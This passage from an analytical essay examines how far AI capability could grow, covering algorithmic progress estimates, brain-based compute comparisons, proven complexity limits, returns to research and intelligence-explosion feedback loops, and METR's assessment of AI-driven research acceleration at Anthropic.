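| No learning at all | 30 years | 30 years |

If each doubling takes at least six months, the total depends almost entirely on the slowest step in production and hardly at all on the rate of learning. Real delays could be longer, particularly for the first fully automatic factories, which engineers would have to design, test and repair before they could copy them. Even a doubling every six months would be very fast for heavy industry, given that the world economy takes more than twenty years to double.

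## Can better software get round a hardware ceiling?

Better software can make a fixed stock of computers far more capable, so ability can keep rising after hardware reaches its limit. Several estimates put the gain from better AI software at about threefold a year. Nobody knows how far these gains can go, but Forethought guesses, with little confidence, that they could total a factor of 10<sup>12</sup>. Mathematicians have proved limits on what any software can do, but these don't rule out machines much more intelligent than people.

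### The same machine with a better method

Suppose a computer has to find one name in an alphabetical list of a million. If it starts at the top, it checks half a million names on average. If it checks the middle name, discards the half that can't contain the target and repeats, it needs about 20 checks. The second method makes the same computer about 25,000 times as fast at this task.

No program that only compares names can guarantee to do much better than about 20 comparisons, because 19 yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 2<sup>19</sup>, or 524,288, possibilities. This limit is a theorem, but a hash table gets round it by using the letters of a name to calculate where in memory to look. It usually finds the entry in one or two steps.

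Even the most basic algorithms had room to improve in 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists an OpenAI model's results in theoretical computer science, including a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers. Multiplying such tables is most of what AI chips do. For tables with n rows, the schoolbook method takes n<sup>3</sup> multiplications. The new method takes about n<sup>2.25</sup>, down from the previous record of about n<sup>2.37</sup>. No method can beat n<sup>2</sup>, because writing down the answer takes that many steps.

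For tables with n = 10,000 rows, n<sup>2.25</sup> is a billion and n<sup>3</sup> is a trillion. But these formulas leave out a constant factor, which was so large in earlier record-holding methods that they were faster only on tables too big for any computer. AI chips still use essentially the schoolbook method.

AI software has improved mostly through better ways of training models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that researchers usually measure an innovation by how much it reduces the compute needed to train a model to the same ability. This gain is the software part of effective compute.

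### How fast is AI software improving?

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) instead measured the cost of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score. That cost fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because of competition and cheaper hardware. After restricting the comparison to open models and dividing by the fall in hardware prices, the paper attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, compares these two results with a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario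 Amodei, and notes that all three agree well. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one result is about training a model and the other is about running a finished one.

Other methods give very different answers. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* held the amount of data and model size fixed and found much slower progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked over time the least training compute that any model had needed to reach each of several ability levels.

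| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Time to halve the cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gundlach | Training at fixed data and model size | 1.6 times | 18 months |
| Epoch AI | Pretraining to a given performance | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a model at a given score | 3 times | 8 months |
| MIRI | Catching up with an ability that already exists | 60 times | 2 months |

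The highest figure is the least relevant to a hardware ceiling because it includes gains from catching up. A developer who is behind can copy published methods and train a small model on text from a larger one, but the developer of the most capable model has nothing better to copy. The lowest figure may be too low because it leaves out gains from choosing a better model size or better data, which are also software improvements.

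Some of the measured gains also depend on growing hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a model works on each piece of text. In the example, the design multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a training run of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and by 4 in a run of 10<sup>25</sup>. If hardware stops growing before developers can do the larger run, they don't get the larger gain.

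Davidson's other example, also invented, shows how to correct for this:

1. A company trains a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026.
2. The 2025 methods would have needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the gain appears to be 3.3 times.
3. The company then tests the 2026 methods with only 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to match that result.
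4. On fixed hardware, the gain is therefore 2.5 times.

Davidson considers this correction small, and for one year it is. Compounded over ten years, it reduces the gain from 170,000-fold to about 10,000-fold. That is still a lot of progress on the same computers, but the difference is a reason to distrust long extrapolations from years in which training runs grew fivefold annually.

### A sudden improvement in 2026

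Newer evidence comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on the company's own code, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

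This change is striking, but the graph combines hardware and software gains, because loss also falls when a company trains a larger model on more data. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then benefited from two years of research and a lot of unused computing power at once. If so, the steep part of the graph shows delayed progress, and the pace should fall again. Less than a year of data can't rule this out.

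Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports further doubts. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which may affect the comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks Ord is probably wrong, but notes that OpenAI admits the test data is a small sample.

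Loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as coding and solving science problems. That stage can make a model much more capable. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. The o3 model needed extra training and does more computing per answer, but it shows that a developer can get a much more capable system without a better pretrained model.

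### The brain as a benchmark

The human brain is our only proof that a certain amount of computing is enough for human intelligence. We know its power use better than the other relevant figures. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the brain has 86 billion neurons and uses 20% of a resting body's energy. A resting adult uses roughly 100 watts, so the brain uses about 20, and this estimate is unlikely to be off by more than a few watts.

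The brain's operations per second are much less certain, because nobody knows how much of what happens inside a neuron matters for thought. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reviewed several methods in 2020 and thought that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities. His main range was 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>, though he didn't rule out higher figures. The figure of 10<sup>16</sup> in Horgan's 2008 essay, which comes from counting synapses and pulses, falls inside that range.

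Thirty years is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so a brain running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s does about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by the age of thirty. Carlsmith's range gives totals from 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The training run for xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 500 times the middle estimate and 5 times the highest.

On a middle estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, the brain's 20 watts give it 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/J. That is about 30 times as efficient as a site full of Nvidia's Rubin chips doing 16-bit arithmetic, but only 2.5 times as efficient as the same site doing four-bit arithmetic. Over thirty years, a brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, half of what an average American home uses in a year. Grok 4's training would have needed at least 19,000 times as much, even with H100 chips running at peak efficiency. On the same estimate of the brain's speed,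 most of that gap comes from the larger number of operations in training, which better software could reduce.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because Grok 4 knows far more facts than any person, while people learn to do many things that it can't. A newborn also starts with a brain shaped by evolution. The human genome contains less than a gigabyte of information, too little to specify every synapse, so much of what we inherit must be closer to a learning program than to knowledge. That program takes little compute to run, but evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find it, and AI researchers may have to search a lot too.

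The brain is also unlikely to be the best possible design. According to Scientific American, the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his colleagues calculated that axons, the wires that connect neurons, become impossibly noisy below about 150 to 200 nanometres in diameter. The brain's thinnest axons are already close to that limit. Thicker axons don't help much either, since doubling the width doubles the energy use but speeds up the signals by only about 40%. These limits apply to brains that use neurons, but an engineer, unlike evolution, can start again with different parts.

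### Forethought's estimate

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses the brain to estimate how far software could improve:

1. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP.
2. If GPT-6 is as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was of GPT-2, training it will take 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP.
3. If each of GPT-6's operations is as useful as one of the brain's, its training is 100,000 times less efficient than human learning. Software can therefore improve by at least 5 orders of magnitude.
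4. Human learning is not optimal. People spend little of their time on focused study, the brain gets too little training for its size, and its algorithms have to suit biology. Better data and algorithms could add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.
5. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

The other parts of the estimate concern hardware. For chips, Forethought starts from 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/J and assumes that an operation on eight-bit numbers must erase about 10 bits, which gives a Landauer limit of 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/J. For production, it assumes that AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and could use 100 times that share. It also assumes that solar power on Earth could multiply the energy supply by 3,000. Capturing all of the Sun's output would multiply it by another billion.

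| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | 12 | 40 |
| Chip technology | 6 (2 with standard chips) | 20 |
| Chip production, using energy on Earth | 5 | 17 |
| Chip production, using all the Sun's energy | 14 | 47 |

Software alone would therefore raise effective compute by 12 orders of magnitude. Software and chip technology together would give 18, and adding production would give 23 on Earth or 32 with the Sun's entire energy output.

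The solar figures are the most reliable, because astronomers know how much energy the Sun gives off. The chip figure is near the optimistic end of its range. If an operation has to erase 300 bits, the middle of the range in Ho and colleagues' work, the gain is closer to 5 orders of magnitude than 6. The software figure is the largest of the Earth-based figures and by far the least certain. Forethought calls the document a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. The note also leaves out regulation and other human constraints, and Forethought warns that progress could slow long before these limits.

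Step 2 is already out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 models in 2026, and they can hardly have taken 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP to train. That would be 200 times Grok 4's training run and 25 times what the Abilene site's chips could perform in a single run in 2026. If we replace 10<sup>29</sup> with 4 × 10<sup>27</sup>, the estimate for Abilene, and keep everything else the same, the remaining room for software falls from 12 orders of magnitude to 10.6. The ceiling is unchanged, but AI started closer to it than Forethought assumed.

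A bigger problem is how little computation training would need at the ceiling. Twelve orders of magnitude below 10<sup>29</sup> is 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so a single H100 could train a system as capable as an educated adult in less than two minutes, or in a tenth of a second at the top of Forethought's range. With today's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP run would produce a model with around 30 million parameters, a fiftieth of the size of GPT-2. It is hard to believe that 30 million numbers could hold what an adult knows, however well someone chose them.

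This makes it doubtful that software could reach human ability with 12 orders of magnitude less computing. It is weaker evidence about how much more ability software could get out of a large computer, since some methods become more useful at scale, and nobody has a good way to estimate that gain.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, assumes a much lower limit for software than Forethought does. If the limit were half of Forethought's, or 6 orders of magnitude, the total on Earth would fall from 23 orders of magnitude to 17. Better software would still let today's computers do a million times as much. If software kept improving threefold a year, that would take about 13 years, compared with 25 years for 12 orders of magnitude. The pace might change once AI does the research.

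### Proven limits on software

Mathematicians have proved that no program can solve certain problems quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of one such result, VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The result concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas are identical except that the determinant has some minus signs where the permanent has only plus signs.

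This small difference greatly changes the amount of computation needed. A computer can find the determinant of a table with 100 rows in about 330,000 multiplications. The best known method for the permanent needs about 10<sup>32</sup> operations, which would take an H100 four billion years. The theorem shows that better software can't completely close this gap. The number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the number of rows, whether a person or an AI writes the program.

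Conjectured limits are less secure. One example is the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2<sup>cn</sup> steps in the worst case, for some constant c above 0. Many other supposed limits rested on it. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proofs that the hypothesis is false, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported that a simpler refutation followed within about a month.

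This removed a limit that many experts had believed in, but did not make any computer faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and conditions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2<sup>266</sup>).

The gap between theory and practice is just as wide in linear programming. This is the task of finding the best plan when all the costs and constraints are simple sums, such as deciding how much of each product a factory should make. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, describes two results that OpenAI released in the same week of November 2026:

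- One is an algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps depends only on how many variables and constraints there are. Earlier algorithms with comparable guarantees could need more steps if the numbers had more digits.
- The other concerns the simplex method, which walks from corner to corner of a many-sided shape that represents all the allowed plans. OpenAI proved that on some shapes even the shortest walk takes more steps than any fixed power of the number of sides.

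The first result shows that a better algorithm existed for one of the most thoroughly studied problems in computing. Huiberts explains that the second hardly matters in practice, although it seems unfavorable to one of the field's most useful programs. The smallest shape in the proof has 10<sup>10<sup>19</sup></sup> dimensions, and real simplex programs don't follow the textbook method. For example, they shift the constraints slightly, and Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that a version of this avoids the difficulty.

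### What quantum computers change

Quantum computers can solve some problems that would take an ordinary computer far too long. The best-known example is finding the factors of a large number, for which Peter Shor discovered a fast quantum algorithm in 1994. Measuring a quantum computer reveals only one candidate answer, so the algorithm has to make the right one likely, as Aaronson explained in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005). The common belief that a quantum computer tries all possible answers at once and picks the right one is therefore wrong.

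If a problem has no structure to exploit, even a quantum computer offers a limited speedup. It can search N possibilities in about √N steps, and Charles Bennett and three colleagues proved in 1994 that no quantum algorithm can do better. A 3-SAT problem with 100 variables has 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, possible answers, so a brute-force quantum search would take about 10<sup>15</sup> steps. With 200 variables, it would take about 10<sup>30</sup>. Quantum computing therefore doubles the number of variables that brute-force search can handle, provided quantum steps are as fast and reliable as ordinary ones.

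The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem strengthens the case that quantum speedups need structure in the data. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence proved it in early November 2026 with an AI research system. Under the theorem, a quantum computer can't answer a yes-or-no question about a long string of data with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer needs on most random inputs. Shor's algorithm doesn't contradict this, because it relies on a repeating pattern that random data almost never contains.

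Quantum hardware would therefore speed up only some of a self-improving machine's work. It would help greatly with factoring and with simulating molecules and materials, where physics supplies the structure. Faster simulations could speed up research on better chips.

### Hard problems and useful intelligence

For some problems, faster hardware barely helps in the worst case. The best known algorithms that guarantee the shortest route through n cities take about 2<sup>n</sup> steps, so a computer twice as fast can handle only about one more city in the same time. The 67 doublings that Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter would allow would add about 67 cities.

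But in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points and proved that it was the shortest. The 2<sup>n</sup> figure is a guarantee for the worst possible map, and real maps have patterns that a good program can use. The same is true of other problems in planning and design. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) describes how OpenAI's model settled three open problems from MIPLIB, a standard collection of difficult optimisation problems, in 11 to 34 minutes each. In one case it took 20 minutes to prove that a solution from 2019 was the best possible. Success on three problems doesn't show that the model can solve every problem of this type, and there are good theoretical reasons to think it can't.

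An exact answer is also often unnecessary. A delivery company loses very little if its route is 1% longer than the best one. Calculating the permanent exactly is hard, but since 2001 there has been a fast method for approximating it as closely as anyone likes, if the table has no negative numbers.

Chess is the clearest example of how little we can learn about intelligence from a proof that a problem is hard. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that, in a version of chess for boards of any size, the time needed to work out who wins from a given position grows exponentially with the size of the board. No future software will change that. Yet a chess program on a phone now beats the world champion, because it only has to choose better moves than a person does. The same mathematical limits apply to people and machines, so they don't determine how far one can get ahead of the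 other.

Hardness does matter when someone has chosen a problem because it is hard. Cryptographers look for problems that are hard in almost every case, and an approximate answer usually doesn't help anyone read an encrypted message. If the cryptographers have chosen well, even a vastly more intelligent machine couldn't break the code by computing, though it might find a way to steal the key.

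## Would progress slow long before the ceiling?

Progress could slow long before machines reach a physical ceiling if each discovery takes more work than the last and better machines don't make up for it. Estimates differ on whether progress in AI software would slow down or speed up. In 2026 METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI, but a year of data isn't enough to show whether the pace will keep rising.

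### Returns to research

The returns to research, r, are the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Then:

1. To double the software's efficiency, the researchers must multiply their cumulative effort by 2<sup>1/r</sup>.
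2. The next doubling multiplies it by the same factor again, so it takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much work as the last one.
3. Twice as many researchers are now doing that work.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2<sup>1/r</sup>/2 times as long as the one before.

Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. If r is 2, the next doubling needs 1.4 times the work but has twice the workers, so it takes 71% as long. If r is 0.5, it needs four times the work, so even with twice the workers it takes twice as long.

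*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites an estimate by Davidson and Houlden that r is about 1.2 for AI software, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows what these values would mean if the first doubling took a year.

| Returns to research | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long as the last | 18,000 years | 590 million years |
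| 0.8 | 1.2 times as long | 25 years | 164 years |
| 1 | The same time | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 89% as long | 6.3 years | 8.3 years |
| 3.6 | 61% as long | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |

The range runs from near-stagnation to an explosion that ends in less than three years, so the middle estimate is not very informative. The range is this wide partly because nobody knows exactly how fast research effort has grown. If software efficiency triples every year while effort doubles, r is about 1.6. If effort quadruples instead, r is only about 0.8.

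### The effort behind Moore's law

Moore's law is the best-known case of research getting harder. Thorstad (2024) reports in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues calculated that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling on schedule only because, by 2014, the industry was putting 18 times as much research into each doubling.

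The same figures imply high returns to research effort, which favors self-improvement. In those 43 years chips doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings. That makes r about 5, which Davidson and colleagues also estimate from historical data on computing per dollar. Human effort doubled only about every ten years. If the chips had been doing the research, effort would have doubled every two years along with them, and progress would have accelerated.

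There are two reasons not to expect an r of 5 in future. The historical figure is based on all the industry's research spending, including laboratories and equipment, and an AI that only thinks would supply just part of that. Returns have probably also fallen. Imec's roadmap projects that transistor density will double about every seven years. If effort still doubles every ten years, r for density alone is now about 1.5, and it should fall further as chips approach their limits.

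### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues separate AI's effect on its own progress into three loops: AI improves software, AI designs better chips and better ways of making them, and AI and robots build more chip factories. The table shows their estimates of the probability that each loop would be strong enough to make progress accelerate once AI had taken over the work.

| Loop | Main delay | Accelerates by itself | Accelerates together with the loops above |
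| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 50% |
| Chip technology | About a year to make as many new chips as already exist | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | 90% |

The probability is higher for the later loops in the table because they have better returns. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so the third loop starts with an r of about 1, and any improvement in the robots raises r further. Scarce raw materials could lower r, though new techniques have more than made up for scarcity in the past.

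The delays also get longer down the table, so the loop most likely to accelerate takes the longest to start. If the software loop is too weak, progress could slow for years and then speed up again when AI improves chips or builds factories. A lasting slowdown is therefore less likely than the 50% for software suggests.

The probabilities are judgements, and they leave out regulation, war and other ways people might interrupt the process. They also concern the start of each loop, and returns would fall as a loop approached its limit.

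The delays limit how sudden an explosion can be more than how far it can go. If each new model took three months to train and quadrupled effective compute, five models would give a thousandfold gain in 15 months. Developers could also shorten the delay. With software ten times as efficient, they could train an equally good model on the same chips in a tenth of the time, although they would give up the chance to train a better one.

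### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that these growth assumptions lack support. His target is the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people:

1. This requires growth that keeps accelerating while intelligence rises many times over. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 and becomes infinite after 18.
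2. Such growth is very unusual, so anyone who predicts it owes us unusually strong evidence.
3. The usual experience is that good ideas become harder to find, as fish do in a pond once someone has caught the ones near the surface.
4. The leading arguments for an intelligence explosion don't show that AI research would be an exception.

Besides Moore's law, Thorstad's evidence for step 3 comes from medicine and farming. The number of drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet crop yields grew more slowly.

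These examples show that research gets harder, which Davidson and colleagues accept. But new drugs and wheat varieties don't do research themselves, so the examples aren't evidence of what happens when the output of research also does the research. Moore's law shows why this matters, because research productivity fell eighteenfold even though returns were far above 1.

World population is a better comparison because people produce both more people and more ideas. A 1960 model fitted past population growth with a hyperbolic curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the population is about 8.3 billion. Growth slowed because richer families chose to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to more people. AI companies have a strong incentive to run more AI researchers when they can, so a similar choice is unlikely to break their feedback loop, but a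 shortage of chips could.

Thorstad also questions whether more computing means more intelligence. If intelligence had doubled along with hardware every two years, it would have grown 33-million-fold in fifty years, and it isn't clear what such a number could mean. This is a good reason not to treat effective compute as a measure of intelligence. Davidson and colleagues distinguish the two, and estimate that it has recently taken a thousandfold increase in effective compute to get one improvement as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If software increased effective compute by thirteen orders of magnitude, that would give about four such improvements.

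Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that accelerating growth would last long enough to make machines hundreds of times more intelligent than people. But he is too confident when he writes that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial", because the middle estimate of r for software is above 1. A change that people can't foresee or steer might also need much less growth than that hypothesis assumes.

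### Can more thinking replace more computing?

An AI company with a million tireless researchers would still have a limited number of chips on which to test their ideas. Economists model this by asking how easily one input can replace another. Let L be the amount of thinking and C the computing available for experiments, both equal to 1 today. If the two matter equally at the start, a standard formula is

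speed of research = (½L<sup>ρ</sup> + ½C<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>.

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily thinking can replace computing. When σ is 0, every idea needs a fixed amount of computing, so more thinking alone achieves nothing. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × C. The table shows how much faster research gets when thinking increases and computing stays the same.

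| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times as much thinking | 1,000 times | Unlimited thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No maximum |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No maximum |

An elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on the speed of research, and that ceiling may be far lower than any limit from physics. Today's data are a poor guide to this bottleneck because elasticities of 0.8 and 1 imply almost the same research speed after a tenfold increase in thinking. The implied speeds differ fourfold after a thousandfold increase, but nobody has observed an increase that large.

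In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from ten years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and got opposite answers from two models. In their basic model, thinking easily replaces computing. In the other, which accounts for realistic experiments getting larger as the leading AI models grow, more thinking is of little use without more computing.

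Good researchers save computing power by testing ideas on small models, stopping hopeless runs early and making fewer mistakes, and better AI researchers could save more. But the benefits of some methods appear only in large models, and even the best researcher can't make a small experiment behave exactly like a large one.

Even with an elasticity of 1, progress needs higher returns to accelerate if computing stays fixed. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to L<sup>0.55</sup> × C<sup>0.45</sup>, where L is thinking and C is computing. With fixed computing, doubling the thinking counts as only 0.55 of a doubling of effort, so the returns to thinking and computing together must exceed 1.8 for progress to accelerate. Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2 already refers to thinking alone, so it should be compared with 1, not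 1.8.

Bottlenecks can also arise within the thinking part of research. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on everything else, and each result needs both in fixed proportions. Then even instant coding would only double their output. METR's Thomas Kwa points out that such a strict bottleneck would also limit how much code they wrote. But Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they used to. Either their other work has sped up too, or they write far more code per idea because coding takes less effort. In the second case, their research output has grown much less than their code output.

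### Does experience hold machines back?

Hawkins expected the need for experience to slow machines down, because even a better learner still has to learn. His claim that machines need experience has held up well. Models became good at programming largely through reinforcement learning, by practising on tasks where a computer can check the answer.

AI models have also improved most at the kinds of tasks they are trained on. Epoch AI found that several measures of ability began to rise faster around the time in 2024 when developers started training models to reason step by step. An index built from a test called WeirdML V2 showed no such acceleration. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and recent training has not focused on these conditions. If the faster improvement came simply from greater general ability, it should have appeared on this test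 too.

But Hawkins's conclusion doesn't follow for software. A model can practise programming on thousands of computers at once, so to gain more experience it mostly needs more computing power.

Some research skills are harder to practise. A developer finds out whether a new method works in a full-size model only after an expensive run that may take months, and no company does thousands of those. Both people and machines therefore have to learn from few examples which methods are worth such a run.

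Hawkins's argument is strongest for chips. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over chip research later than software, partly because specialists pass on much of their knowledge through apprenticeship and the experiments are physical. If a new chip takes a year to design and three months to manufacture, instant design would make each round five times as fast, and any further speedup would require faster factories.

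### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the method. METR staff, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but let it use Anthropic's models for free.

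The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than its competitors'. METR concluded overall that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Progress on messier work, such as choosing a research direction, may not have sped up as much.

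METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more productive the researchers would have to be. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment:

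1. Effective compute depends on both training compute and software. If only software progress speeds up, it has to go two to three times as fast for the total to go twice as fast.
2. If thinking and experimental computing matter equally and computing stays on its old trend, this takes the square of that increase in thinking, or four to nine times as much.
3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary increase is perhaps tenfold.

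Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which fits. But people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, and afterwards believed it had made them faster.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes step 2. A company whose researchers had become much more productive would want to give them more computing for experiments. Using Greenblatt's formula, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. A simple version of the calculation assumes that thinking and experimental computing grew by the same factor. Thinking would then account for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

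METR is confident about training compute, but that doesn't resolve this question, because experiments use separate computing from the final model's training. But Tadepalli infers the increase in computing for experiments from the company's incentives, and the public evidence doesn't settle how large it was. If he is right, the acceleration at Anthropic depended on a growing supply of chips, which makes it weaker evidence that software progress could keep accelerating on fixed hardware.

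Controlled experiments would be more convincing than self-reports, but they have become hard to run. In February, METR (2026) reported that newer models did speed programmers up, but that its old method of comparing work with and without AI had become unreliable because many programmers no longer want to work without AI.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids that problem by comparing two models. METR randomly assigned participants either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight working hours to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment was a small pilot with a single task whose result is easy to measure, which is the kind of work where AI helps most.

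### Faster progress or accelerating progress?

A one-time increase in productivity speeds up progress for a while but doesn't start an explosion. Suppose a company's research effort doubles every year, and AI makes every researcher ten times as productive but then doesn't improve further. Progress is ten times as fast at first, but the researchers also reach the harder problems sooner, so it is only 1.8 times as fast as under the old trend after one year and 1.3 times after two. Progress eventually returns to its old rate, with the company permanently 3.3 years ahead of where it would have been.

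Cotra notes that AI's contribution must therefore keep growing just to hold progress at double its old speed. It must grow even faster for progress to accelerate further.

Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at the release of its Mythos model. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic's unreleased models count against this because they continue the steeper trend. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. This is some evidence of a lasting change, but it covers only a year.

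Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss with two straight lines that meet in February 2026, so their curve describes one change of pace and not continuing acceleration. However, each further fall in loss normally takes a larger multiple of compute than the last. If that still holds, even a straight line means that effective compute is growing at an increasing rate.

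overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. At the new pace, getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old one.

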